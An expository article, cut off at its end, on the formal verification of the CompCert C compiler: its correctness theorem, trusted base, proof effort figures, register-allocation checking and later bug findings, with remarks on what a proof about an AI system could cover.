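# Formal verification of advanced AI systems and the lessons of the CompCert compiler

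## Machine-checked proofs and how their cost is counted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise written specification for every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. The best-known result in the field is CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates source code (in this case, C) into instructions a processor can execute. The CompCert project says its compiler handles almost all of C, supports four processor families, and has a mathematical proof that the generated code behaves as the source program prescribes.

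*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on another verified compiler, puts the CompCert proof at about three person-years and 42,000 lines. A compiler is a moderately sized program with a well-understood job. An advanced AI model is far larger, and nobody can write down in full what its job is. Scaling up CompCert's effort per line doesn't settle whether proving such a model safe, or proving anything about it, is feasible, because a person-year figure can cover quite different work from one project to the next, and "an AI system" can mean several different things that a proof might be about.

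A specification states exactly what a system must do. For a compiler, it fits in one sentence, which Blazy (2023) gives in *Verified compilation*: "The generated code must behave as prescribed by the semantics of the source program." This property is usually called semantic preservation. The semantics of a language is a mathematical definition of what every program in that language does when it runs. Proving semantic preservation requires such a definition for both the source language and the target language.

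A specification also permits everything it does not forbid. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, his account of CompCert, Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program with an error message would count as verified, because it would never produce wrong code. The proof would not show that such a compiler is useless.

A machine-checked proof is one in which a proof assistant has accepted every step. People write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in the proof assistant, a program that checks each step mechanically. The main proof assistants are Rocq (formerly Coq, the name most of the literature still uses), Isabelle and Lean.

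### A compiler small enough to prove on one page

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) contains the first published proof that a compiler is correct. The compiler handled sums of constants and variables, and its target machine had a single working register, the accumulator (Leroy, summarizing the history, describes a stack machine instead). The version with a stack has since become a standard exercise. The one below is from *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, a chapter of a Rocq textbook, in simpler notation.

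The source language has whole numbers, plus and times, so (2 + 2) × 7 is a program. The target machine keeps a stack of numbers and has two kinds of instruction. One pushes a number onto the stack. The other removes the top two numbers, adds or multiplies them, and pushes the result. Two short definitions give the value of an expression and its compiled code, with `op` standing for either operation and the semicolon joining pieces of code end to end:

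```
value(n)         =  n
value(a op b)    =  value(a) op value(b)

compile(n)       =  push n
compile(a op b)  =  compile(b) ; compile(a) ; op
```

For (2 + 2) × 7 the compiler produces: push 7, push 2, push 2, add, multiply. The stack grows to 2, 2, 7, shrinks to 4, 7, and ends as the single number 28. Write `run(p, s)` for the stack that results from running code p on a starting stack s, or an error if an operation finds fewer than two numbers to work on. The correctness statement is then that, for every expression e,

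```
run(compile(e), empty stack)  =  a stack holding only value(e)
```

The statement also rules out the error, which is a small bonus.

There are infinitely many expressions, so the proof has to go by induction on how an expression is built. One shows that the statement holds for a bare number, and then that it holds for `a op b`, assuming it holds for the smaller expressions a and b (the induction hypothesis). This induction gets stuck when one tries it, although a textbook might just write "by a routine induction on e", as the chapter remarks.

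In the example, the machine runs the code for 7 before the code for 2 + 2, so the stack already holds a 7 when the code for 2 + 2 starts. The induction hypothesis for 2 + 2 covers only runs that start from an empty stack, so it doesn't apply, and the proof can't continue. The compiler is correct and the statement is true, but the statement is too weak to prove by induction as it stands.

The cure is to prove something stronger. For every expression e, every stack s and every further piece of code p:

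```
run(compile(e) ; p,  s)  =  run(p,  value(e) on top of s)
```

In words, compiled code puts the expression's value on top of whatever was there, leaves the rest alone, and lets the machine carry on with p. Now the induction works. For a bare number n, the code is `push n`, and running it puts n on top of s, as required. For a compound expression the steps are these, with `::` for "on top of":

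```
run(compile(a op b) ; p,  s)
  = run(compile(b) ; compile(a) ; op ; p,  s)    definition of compile
  = run(compile(a) ; op ; p,  value(b) :: s)     hypothesis for b
  = run(op ; p,  value(a) :: value(b) :: s)      hypothesis for a
  = run(p,  (value(a) op value(b)) :: s)         one machine step
  = run(p,  value(a op b) :: s)                  definition of value
```

The third and fourth lines each use the hypothesis with a different stack and a different remainder of code, so it has to hold for all stacks and remainders. The original theorem is the case where s is the empty stack and p contains no code.

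There is more than one way to strengthen the statement. Blazy generalises over the stack only and proves separately that running two pieces of code joined together is the same as running one after the other. Hutton and Bahr (2017), in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, meet the same obstacle on a machine with registers. Their natural specification starts from an empty memory, and they have to generalise it to an arbitrary memory before induction is possible. Much of the work in large proofs is finding a stronger statement that one can prove.

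### What remains to be trusted

Anyone who accepts the toy theorem need not read the proof above. In Rocq, people build proofs by issuing commands called tactics, which construct a complete proof in a simple formal language. A comparatively small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that tactics can therefore work in any way, even by calling outside tools, without adding to what users must trust. The same reasoning applies to a proof written by an AI agent.

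The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the kernel, which has had bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug found in Coq every year. One old bug let users prove a false statement using a data type with more than 255 cases. They still think it highly unlikely that such a bug would hide a real compiler error by accident, because the error would have to look correct to reviewers and occur too rarely for tests to catch. That seems right if the team is acting in good faith.

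A more ordinary risk comes from axioms, the statements that a development assumes without proof. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who means to assume that some natural number is below 10 but types "below 0". No such number exists, so the assumption can be used to prove any statement, including false ones.

A person also has to read the definitions, because a proof assistant cannot detect when one doesn't match what its author intended. In the toy example, `value` and `run` both look up the meaning of "times" in the same place. If somebody had mistakenly defined it there as addition, source and machine would be wrong in the same way, and Rocq would still accept the proof. McCarthy and Painter noticed the harmless side of this in 1967, when they remarked that their theorem does not depend on any property of the operation +.

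Finally, the definitions may not match the physical computer, because `run` is a mathematical function and a real processor may behave differently. Before the compiler can be used, Rocq must also translate it into the programming language OCaml, so the trusted base includes the translator and the OCaml compiler.

### Counting the effort

The toy example shows why lines of proof are an unreliable measure of effort. *Library Cpdt.StackMachine* proves the strengthened statement twice, first by hand in 21 commands and then in one line, using a tactic from the textbook's own library that handles the tedious part. Whether the second proof took less work depends on whether one counts the work of writing the library.

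That question arises on a large scale with seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose developers completed its first proof in 2009. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the verification at about 20 person-years, where a person-year is one person's full-time work for a year. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, gives about 25. The larger figure covers the kernel's design, documentation and programming as well as the proof, and includes considerable new research, tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems estimates that a second attempt would need less than 10. All three figures are defensible measures of the effort, though the last is a forecast by the people who did the work.

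The proof-to-code ratio, lines of proof divided by lines of the verified program, depends on which code is counted and when the proof is measured. Trustworthy Systems reports 200,000 lines of proof and 8,700 lines of C for seL4, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. But the proof covered only 7,500 of those lines of C, which raises the ratio to about 27. By 2015 the proofs related to seL4 had grown to around 500,000 lines, as the developers added features and proved further properties. The 2009 figure of 25 person-years excludes this later work, so it does not measure the effort of maintaining and extending a verified system after it is finished.

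The ratio is harder to calculate for CompCert because Leroy's team wrote most of the compiler in Rocq, so a count of Rocq lines includes both program and proof. The reported totals also depend on the date. The figures quoted earlier were three person-years and 42,000 lines. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives four person-years and 50,000 lines, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives six person-years and about 100,000 lines as of 2018.

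Calendar time is different from person-years, but people mix the two without warning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists the person-years for CompCert and seL4 next to "six years" for the Feit–Thompson theorem, a large result in algebra, which appears to be the elapsed time for a whole team. For human teams, person-years usually exceed calendar years. With AI agents, human labour can be less than the elapsed time. The same essay reports that an agent finished a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, and its supervisor was away from the desk for parts of that time. Four days is therefore an upper limit on the human labour, and it leaves out the cost of computing.

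### Two meanings of "certify"

Researchers in this field often call a program "certified" when it has a certificate, meaning a formal proof that somebody else can check. Leroy describes certifying compilers, which produce a proof along with each piece of code, so that the recipient can run a checker instead of trusting the sender.

A regulator certifies an aircraft or a security product by approving it for a particular use, based on evidence that normally includes tests, reviews and documents about how the developers worked. A proof can be part of that evidence. Engineers use the term "certification credit" when a regulator accepts a tool's result in place of a check it would otherwise require.

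A system can have a machine-checked proof without being certified by an authority, and vice versa. Trustworthy Systems argues that the traditional route to a high grade under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, would give less assurance than its proof does. That may well be true for the property the proof covers, but an authority also has to ask whether that was the right property to prove and whether the system will be used in the conditions the proof assumed. Calling an AI system "certified safe" could mean either that it has a checked proof or that an authority has approved it.

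### What a proof about an AI system would be about

People wrote the rules that CompCert and seL4 follow, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights or parameters, until the outputs score well. A large language model has billions of weights. The program that does the arithmetic can be quite short, and the same program can run models that behave differently because their weights differ. The program's length in lines is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to prove about the model.

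A proof could target the code that runs the model, including the arithmetic routines and the compiler and operating system underneath. The specification would be that the machine computes the function the weights define, so a verified system would still produce a harmful answer if the weights determine one. This code is the same sort of object as CompCert, so the existing record of costs applies fairly directly.

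Another target is **the trained network**, with its weights fixed. One might prove that for every input in a certain range, the output stays within certain bounds. Such a statement can be exact because a network is a mathematical function. It is harder to find an exact statement that is also worth proving. "This output never exceeds 5" is easy to write as a formula over the network's numbers, but nobody knows how to write "the model never deceives its user" that way.

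The most ambitious target is **the system's effects in the world**. A proof about these effects needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and its conclusion applies to the real surroundings only as far as the model is accurate. In the toy proof, the function `run` was a model of a processor. Processor makers document what each instruction does, but no comparable document exists for the people and institutions that an AI system deals with.

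## How the CompCert compiler was proved correct and what it cost

The toy compiler in the previous section leaves out most of what makes a real compiler hard to reason about. Its programs always finish, never crash, and produce a single number, whereas C programs can run forever, crash, read sensors, and write to a screen. Leroy developed CompCert with colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. Before he could prove anything, he needed a statement of correctness that covered all these behaviors.

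### The 2009 theorem

His statement concerns what an outside observer could see. The observable behaviour of a program, written B, consists of its inputs and outputs in order, together with how the run ends. The program can terminate, run forever, or "go wrong", which means that it attempts an operation with no defined meaning, such as writing past the end of an array. `S ⇓ B` means that program S runs with behaviour B. The compiler, `Comp`, takes a source program S and returns either `OK(C)`, where C is the compiled code, or `Error`. With `Wrong` as the set of all behaviours that go wrong, the theorem is:

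```
∀ S, C, B ∉ Wrong :    Comp(S) = OK(C)  ∧  S ⇓ B   ⟹   C ⇓ B
```

In words: if compilation succeeds and the source program has a behaviour that is not an error, the compiled code has that behaviour too.

Useful compilers don't meet the stronger standard that the source program S and the compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours. If S divides by zero and never uses the result, S goes wrong, but a good compiler deletes the useless division, so C doesn't. The C language also leaves some choices to the compiler. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, give the example of f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". The language allows either order of evaluation, so the source program has two legal outputs, fg and gf. CompCert calls g first, so the compiled program can only print gf.

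The theorem runs from source to compiled code, so by itself it guarantees that C has the behaviour B but not that C has no other. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, rules out other behaviours by also proving that the target assembly language is deterministic. An assembly program given the same inputs has only one behaviour, so B must be the only behaviour of C. He chose this approach because the source-to-target direction is much easier to prove. The proof can go by induction on the execution steps of S.

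The current theorem is slightly different. By the time of Leroy (2014), *Compiler verification for fun and profit*, the source language included expressions with side effects, and the theorem ran in the other direction, from compiled code to source. For every behaviour of the compiled code, the source program has either the same behaviour or one that the compiled code "improves" by replacing an undefined behaviour with something else. The two behaviours must still agree up to the point where the source program goes wrong.

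### What the theorem leaves out

The condition B ∉ Wrong excludes a lot of real C code. Leroy and colleagues give a four-line program that declares an array of two elements and then writes to a third. CompCert might put the stray write into unused space, where it does no harm. It might overwrite the function's return address, after which anything can happen. Or it might delete the write because the program never reads the array. The theorem is compatible with all three outcomes. A program with a buffer overflow still has one after a verified compiler translates it. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to show by other means that the source program is free of such errors.

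Behaviours also don't record running time, so the theorem would hold even for a compiler that produced absurdly slow code. Leroy therefore had to measure speed separately, using a small home-made set of test programs. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as code from the standard compiler GCC with optimization turned off, but 7% slower than GCC's code at its first optimization level and 12% slower at its second. Leroy thought the set was too small for firm conclusions, but he considered the performance adequate for critical embedded software.

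Nor does the theorem promise that compilation succeeds. Leroy treats that as a matter of quality, to check by testing.

The 2009 proof also assumes that memory is infinite. A real processor has a limited stack, the region of memory where functions keep their local data. CompCert can increase a program's stack use by an arbitrary amount, because it stores values there when they don't fit in the processor's registers. Leroy concedes that a program that runs correctly within a given amount of stack can therefore run out once compiled, which he says significantly weakens the theorem. He suggests establishing the memory bound on the compiled code, where a simple analysis suffices if the program avoids recursion and function pointers, as critical embedded programs generally do.

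### Fourteen passes and eight intermediate languages

In 2009 the verified part of CompCert translated Clight, a large subset of C, into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. The parser before it and the assembler and linker after it had no proof. The translation took 14 passes and used 8 intermediate languages. An early pass replaced C's loops with one kind of infinite loop and explicit exits, and later passes chose machine instructions, simplified calculations, assigned registers, and laid out the stack.

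The proof can follow this structure because semantic preservation composes. Suppose one verified compiler translates language L1 to L2, another translates L2 to L3, and they run in sequence, stopping with an error if either reports one. If the intermediate program preserves the behaviour of the source, and the final code preserves that of the intermediate program, then the final code preserves the behaviour of the source. Leroy calls this step trivial. It allows people to prove each pass correct without considering the other thirteen.

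The drawback is that every intermediate language needs its own formal semantics. Each definition takes only 300 to 600 lines, compared with 1,100 for Clight. Many of the languages differ only slightly, and an ordinary compiler would treat them as one. Leroy found it easier to keep them separate, because each semantics can record what one pass guarantees to the next. For example, a called function may overwrite some registers, so in the language produced by register allocation, the semantics of a call sets all such registers to an undefined value. If the allocator had left a value needed after the call in one of them, the proof of that pass would fail.

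When compiler passes are merged, their proofs grow in difficulty faster than in length. The first published version of CompCert used a single pass to assign registers, move values that didn't fit to the stack, and enforce the calling conventions. Leroy reports that splitting this pass in two made the proofs simpler overall. He also found that many translations the compiler literature treats as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

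### Register allocation, step by step

The pass that assigns registers contains both a conventional proof and a way to avoid one. Before this pass, a program can store its values in any number of temporaries, but a processor has a small fixed number of registers. The pass must give each temporary a location, either a register or a slower slot on the stack. Two temporaries can share a location if the program never needs both values at the same time.

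Leroy gives a small example of the code a compiler might produce for adding up an array. The first line multiplies the index i by four, the second reads the number stored that far past address t, the third converts it to floating point, and the fourth adds it to a running total s.

```
                        live before the line
a = i << 2              t, i, s
b = load(t + a)         t, i, s, a
c = float(b)            t, i, s, b
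s = s + c               t, i, s, c
(rest of the program)   t, i, s
```

The right-hand column shows the result of **liveness analysis**, assuming the rest of the program still needs t, i and s. A temporary is live at a point if the program may later read its current value. The compiler works backwards through the instructions. It starts with the set of temporaries live after an instruction, removes the one the instruction writes, then adds the ones it reads, which gives the set live before it. For the last line, that means removing s and then adding s and c. Where the program branches, the compiler takes the union of the sets from all the branches, and in a loop it repeats the calculation until the sets stop changing.

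CompCert's proof shows only that these sets are large enough, not that they are exactly right. If the analysis wrongly lists a temporary as live, the compiler wastes a register, but the code still works. Leroy consistently separates what matters for correctness from what matters for speed, and he remarks that the compiler literature mixes the two.

The compiler next builds an **interference graph**. Each temporary is a node, and an edge joins two temporaries that are live at the same time and so need different locations. In the example, t, i and s interfere with one another and with a, b and c, but a, b and c don't interfere with each other. The proof shows that the graph contains every edge it needs. Extra edges would again only slow the compiled code.

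The third step, **colouring**, chooses a location φ(r) for every temporary r so that no edge joins two temporaries with the same location. Finding a good colouring is hard, so compilers use heuristics. In the example, a and b can both go in integer register R3. The temporary c needs a floating-point register, and s goes on the stack.

Finally, the compiler replaces the program's temporaries with locations. It also deletes any calculation whose result is unused and any instruction that copies a value between two temporaries that now share a location.

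### Why only live registers must agree

To prove that the rewritten program behaves like the original, one imagines running both side by side. The proof needs a relation between their states, written ~, that holds at the start and that every step preserves:

```
if  S1 ~ S1'  and the original steps from S1 to S2 with input/output t,
then the new program steps from S1' to some S2' with the same t,
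and  S2 ~ S2'
```

This is a simulation argument. If the relation holds at the start and every step preserves it, the two runs have the same inputs and outputs, even if they never end. Choosing the relation takes most of the thought. Here it should require that both programs are at the same instruction and have the same contents in memory. The right requirement for the registers is less obvious.

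The proof cannot require every temporary r to always have the same value as its location φ(r), because that would rule out sharing locations, which is the purpose of register allocation. In the example, suppose i is 2, so that the first line sets a to 8, and the second line then loads 50 into b. In the original program, a is still 8, but in the new one a and b share R3, which now contains 50. The values of a and φ(a) therefore differ, which is harmless because no later instruction reads this value of a.

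The relation that works covers live temporaries only. With R for the values of temporaries in the original and R' for the contents of locations in the new program:

```
R(r) = R'(φ(r))    for every r that is live at the current point
```

An ordinary calculation `r = op(x, y)` preserves the agreement between live variables and their assigned locations. If the program needs the result later, x and y are live before the instruction because it reads them. By assumption, their locations hold the same values, so both programs compute the same result v. The original program then stores v in r and the new program stores v in φ(r), so r and φ(r) agree.

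Any other temporary q that is live after the instruction was also live before it, because the instruction didn't write q, and q's value agreed with its location then. That agreement could fail only if writing v into φ(r) overwrote q's location. But q and r are both live after the instruction, so the graph has an edge between them. The colouring therefore gave them different locations, and q's value still agrees with its location.

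If the program doesn't need the result, the compiler has deleted the instruction. The original program changes r and the new one changes nothing, but the relation still holds because it ignores r when r is dead.

The proof treats the remaining kinds of instruction in the same way, and Leroy describes this work as routine once one has the right relation. He notes that the textbook rules for liveness and interference are exactly the conditions the proof requires.

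### The verified checker

The argument uses only one fact about the colouring, that interfering temporaries have different locations, so it doesn't matter how the compiler found the colouring. Leroy therefore left the colouring heuristic unproved, in ordinary OCaml code, and wrote a small checker in Coq that examines each colouring the heuristic produces. The checker tests that interfering temporaries have different locations, that no temporary is in a hardware register it must avoid, and that integers and floating-point numbers are in locations of the right kind. He proved that any colouring that passes satisfies all three conditions. If a colouring fails, compilation stops with an error.

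The same idea works for whole passes. Let `Validate(S, C)` be a program that compares source and output. Someone proves, once, that whenever it returns true, C preserves the behaviour of S. Then an unproved compiler followed by this check gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler:

```
Comp'(S) =  if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true
            then OK(C)
            else Error
```

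If the check fails for an optimization whose input and output are in the same language, the compiler can keep the unoptimized program and continue compiling.

Leroy gives the size of four ways to do register allocation. The 2009 design, with its checked colouring, has about 2,600 lines. Another group proved the colouring algorithm itself correct, and their version has 12,000 lines. A third design, which Leroy published with Silvain Rideau in 2010, has an 800-line checker that can check the output of any register allocator. The fourth uses an untrusted heuristic only for advice and has 2,800 lines.

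The 800-line checker goes backwards through both versions of the program, keeping a list of equations such as "b = R3", which means that the temporary b in the original must equal the register R3 in the new code. Suppose it reaches `b = load(t + a)` in the original and `R3 = load(R1 + R3)` in the new code. It removes "b = R3", because this pair of instructions makes it true. If another equation on the list mentions R3, the new code has overwritten a value that is needed later, and the checker rejects the code. Otherwise, it adds "t = R1" and "a = R3", which must hold beforehand for the two loads to give the same result. At the start of the function, the remaining equations must match the locations where the parameters arrive.

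A checker can reject correct output and leave the user with no program, whereas the 12,000-line version and the fourth design always produce one. CompCert's developers evidently thought the risk worth taking. According to the release notes, version 2.0 in June 2013 introduced a new register allocator whose output is checked afterwards, and CompCert (2025), the project's commented listing of its proofs, still describes register allocation that way.

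Verified checkers matter for AI because the guarantee does not depend on how the unproved part was produced. The theorem about the compiler would be the same if a neural network proposed the colourings. However, the method only works for properties that a short program can check.

### Three person-years or six

The 3 person-years and 42,000 lines quoted earlier are Leroy's 2009 figures for the whole compiler, excluding comments and blank lines. Of these lines, 14% are the compilation algorithms, 10% are the semantics of the languages, and 76% are the correctness proof. That makes about 5,900 lines of compiler, 4,200 of semantics and 31,900 of proof, or 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler. Counting the semantics as part of the verification raises the ratio to about 6.

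At 220 working days a year, 3 person-years is 660 person-days, so the project produced about nine lines of proved compiler per person-day.

This rate covers both writing the compiler and proving it correct, because Leroy did the two together and the total doesn't separate them. The lines are also dense. Leroy equates 15,000 lines of CompCert's Coq code with about 60,000 lines of Java. If that factor of four held in 2009, the effort would be nearer 0.03 person-days per line of conventional code. His conversion is rough, but it shows that a comparison with a project written in C could be off by a lot. He says the work had been going on for five calendar years.

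Later sources usually give 6 person-years and 100,000 lines. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to motivate an AI agent that writes proofs. They also appear in *The structure of CompCert*, a web page by AbsInt, the German company that sells the compiler. The figures have been in print since at least Leroy and colleagues (2016), and the earliest primary source seems to be Leroy's slides for a talk in October 2014.

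So both figures are right, but for different versions of the compiler. The sources can be matched to releases by date. The source for the 3 person-year figure can also be matched by features, because it describes a C subset without goto, which CompCert added in release 1.5 in August 2009.

| Source | What the figure covers | Nearest release | Lines of Coq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leroy, 2009 | Back-end only, to PowerPC | 1.5 | 37,000 | 2 |
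| Leroy, 2009 | Whole compiler, from Clight to PowerPC | 1.4 | 42,000 | 3 |
| Leroy, 2011 | Whole compiler, with a larger subset of C | 1.8 | 50,000 | 4 |
| Leroy, 2014 | Whole compiler, to PowerPC, ARM and x86 | 2.4 | 100,000 | 6 |
| Leroy and colleagues, 2016 | The same three processor families | 2.6 | 100,000 | 6 |

The last two rows are identical despite more than a year of development between them, so these are round numbers that nobody updated. They are weak evidence of CompCert's current size.

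In the 2014 breakdown of the 100,000 lines, 15% are the compiler's code, 8% semantics, 17% statements of what to prove, 54% proofs and the rest miscellaneous. Statements and proofs together come to 4.7 lines per line of compiler code, slightly below the 2009 ratio. Tu and colleagues describe the 100,000 lines as proofs "eight times longer than the implementation itself". Leroy's figures don't support that, since even all 100,000 lines are less than seven times the length of the compiler's code.

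On the rounded figures, the first 3 person-years produced 5,900 lines of compiler and the next 3 about 9,100. Some of the later lines support additional processors, which take little work to add because they follow an existing pattern, so the increase doesn't show that proving had become that much easier. Leroy reports that the port to ARM processors took about three weeks, and reorganizing the proofs to hold several processors took another three. The port added 8,800 lines. If one person did all of it, that is roughly 290 lines a day, compared with a project average of about 64.

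### What made the proof tractable

CompCert is deliberately old-fashioned. Leroy calls it "unremarkable" from a compilation standpoint and describes its techniques as textbook technology from the early 1990s. People already understood why these algorithms work, and the task was to make that understanding exact. The developers avoided techniques that were not yet understood well enough. Many advanced optimizations, for example, use a program format called static single assignment, in which each variable receives its value at only one place in the text. Leroy and colleagues explain that CompCert does not use this format because the format's formal properties were poorly understood when the project began. As a result, CompCert's static analyses require more computation and its optimizations are slightly less aggressive.

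The developers also wrote the compiler to suit the proof. Leroy stresses that they started from scratch rather than trying to prove an existing compiler correct. Most of CompCert is a set of mathematical functions in Coq, which they could reason about directly by induction, as with the toy compiler. For a program in a conventional language, they would have needed another layer of logic to connect the code to its specification. Using Coq functions meant rewriting textbook algorithms that change data in place, and compilation took up to twice as long as with GCC at its first optimization level. The developers also limited the project's scope. In 2009 the compiler didn't accept functions with a variable number of arguments, and the proof didn't cover programs whose threads share memory.

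The proof techniques were elementary, and a person supplied most of the steps. Leroy rated the automation as low and thought it could improve. He says writing the proofs was "surprisingly addictive, in a videogame kind of way", though reading them is notoriously difficult. He had worried that each change to a definition would force him to start again, but because the proofs consisted of many separate lemmas, he could keep large parts of them even when he changed the style of the language definitions.

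The specification was short. The theorem relies on definitions of the source and target languages, and the developers could draw on the C standard and the processor's manuals to write them. Leroy considers these definitions the most delicate thing that users still have to trust. For the back-end, they come to about 2,500 lines, including the memory model, which he thinks is arguably few enough for experts to review by hand. Because the theorem only relates one program to another, the developers did not have to define what a good C program is for.

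Finally, the theorem holds for every source program compiled with CompCert, including those written long after the proof. If someone has proved that a source program meets any requirement on its behaviour, the compiled code meets it too, without a separate proof.

Leroy considered proving a weaker theorem, that compilation preserves one given specification. If the specification is "print a prime number" and the source program prints 7, a compiler could then produce code that prints 11. This would leave more room for optimization, but a change in the specification could mean redoing the proof. With the stronger theorem, a team that compiles a new flight controller has nothing to prove about the compiler and only has to make sure that its source code never goes wrong.

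## From CompCert's release in 2008 to aircraft certification in 2026

Leroy's team spread its three, and later six, person-years of work over a much longer period. The start date is slightly unclear. Leroy wrote in 2009 that the work had been going on for five years, while Wikipedia's article on CompCert says the project officially began in 2005 with money from Inria and the French national research agency. Leroy acknowledges an agency grant whose number begins with "05", so some of the work probably came before the grant. Most of the later dates below come from the CompCert project's news list, and the date of the nuclear qualification comes from AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*.

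| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 or 2005 | Work begins |
| March 2008 | First public release, numbered 1.2 |
| July 2009 | Leroy's overview of the compiler and its proof appears |
| July 2012 | Version 1.11 adds a full formalization and proof of floating-point arithmetic |
| May 2014 | Version 2.3 adds a proved parser |
| June 2014 | AbsInt gets a licence from Inria to sell and support the compiler |
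| June 2016 | Version 2.7 extends the formal treatment to programs compiled in separate files |
| 2017 | A German engine maker qualifies CompCert for a nuclear project |
| January 2018 | A paper describes that qualification |
| March 2026 | The project announces a qualification for the ATR 42/72 aircraft |

The 2009 theorem was mathematically complete, but two kinds of evidence about its practical value came later, from people who tried to break the compiler and from people who had to persuade a regulator.

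### Six CPU-years of random programs

If the proof is sound, any wrong code from CompCert should come from a part the proof doesn't cover. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), although they mainly aimed to find bugs in ordinary compilers.

Their tool, Csmith, is a 40,000-line program that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the output, so nobody has to work out the correct output by hand. Every test program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, and a difference in output means at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, if one produces different output from the rest, that one is presumably at fault.

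Comparing compilers is difficult because two correct ones can give different results for the same program. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as evaluation order. A useful test program must avoid undefined behaviour and not depend on unspecified behaviour. Csmith checks each fragment of a program as it generates it and discards any that fail. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow. The resulting programs never "go wrong" in Leroy's sense, so CompCert's theorem applies to them.

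In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code when given valid programs. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

At first, Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert too, and they made it silently generate wrong code. But by early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Yang and colleagues had by then spent about six CPU-years looking for them, the equivalent of one processor running for six years. They were struck that they had found no "middle-end" bugs in CompCert, meaning bugs in the stage that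 optimizes the program, because they had found such bugs in every other compiler.

This is good evidence because the testers had no stake in CompCert and their method had found bugs in every other compiler they tried. But the tests covered less of the C language than the theorem does. Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so the six CPU-years of testing provide no evidence about how CompCert handles them. Yang and colleagues also concluded that a verified compiler still needs testing, partly because the definitions of the source and target languages are complicated and easy to get wrong.

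### The trusted base of 2009 and what became of it

Leroy had been open about where errors could remain. His 2009 paper reduces trusting the whole compiler to trusting four things, listed in the left-hand column below. The other columns draw on the project's release notes and Monniaux and Boulmé's later analysis.

| Trusted in 2009 | Progress since | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions of C and of PowerPC assembly | An interpreter that runs the C definition, so that people can test it (2011) | The definitions, now for several processor families |
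| The parser, assembler and linker | Proofs for the parser (2014) and a type checker (2015) | The preprocessor, part of the step from parsed text to the proved compiler, the assembler and the linker |
| Coq's translation to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | Partial results in separate research projects | Both |
| Coq itself | A proved version of a large part of its kernel, in a separate project | Coq |

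No proof can remove the first item, because the theorem is about those definitions. The second item has shrunk the most. AbsInt supplies a tool called Valex that checks the work of the assembler and linker by comparing the final executable with the assembly program CompCert generated. Valex itself has not been proved correct. Other researchers have extended CompCert with a proved assembler for x86 processors.

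Leroy was least worried about Coq, and he called proving an assembler and linker "feasible, if unexciting". Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs found by 2022 and report that none were in the proved parts or came from Coq's translation to OCaml. Two were in the front-end, in corner cases that real programs rarely reach. In one, a program declared a global array `t` of three characters, and then a local `t` of four characters together with an array `s` of size `sizeof(t)`. Under the standard, `s` should have four elements, but CompCert gave it three and then preserved the meaning of this wrong program through the rest of compilation.

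Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler, in a component that Leroy's paper mentions as unproved but doesn't include in his four items. The proved compiler builds a data structure, which unproved OCaml code turns into assembly text. The same code expands entries that stand for several processor instructions, such as "copy this block of memory". In a variant of CompCert for a Kalray processor, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", and nobody noticed until random programs exposed the error. In CompCert itself, the expansion of the memory-copy operation contained a wrong test for whether two registers were the same. On four processor families, the resulting code was incorrect even though it compiled, assembled and linked without error messages.

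A more worrying error was in the definitions. For each composite instruction, the formal definition of the assembly language lists the registers that the instruction may overwrite. On several processors these lists were incomplete. Some expansions, for example, used the register that holds a function's return address, though it was not on the list. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers, so it seems no wrong code resulted. But a common optimization leaves the return address in that register, instead of saving it to memory, when a function calls no other function. If someone had added this optimization, the proof would still have gone through, and the compiled program could have jumped to the wrong place.

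Monniaux and Boulmé attribute these bugs to familiar causes, such as too many cases to check by eye, no systematic tests, and two files that people had to keep consistent by hand. They suggest that academic researchers pay too much attention to removing Coq's axioms and translator from the trusted base, and too little to checking the assembly definitions against real processors. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no bug in the axioms or translator that made CompCert produce wrong code. Their criticism looks fair on the evidence they present.

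### What an aviation authority asks of a tool

Before CompCert, the makers of critical software dealt with compilers they didn't trust by switching off the optimizations and reviewing the assembly code by hand. A formally verified compiler offers an alternative only if the certification authority accepts it.

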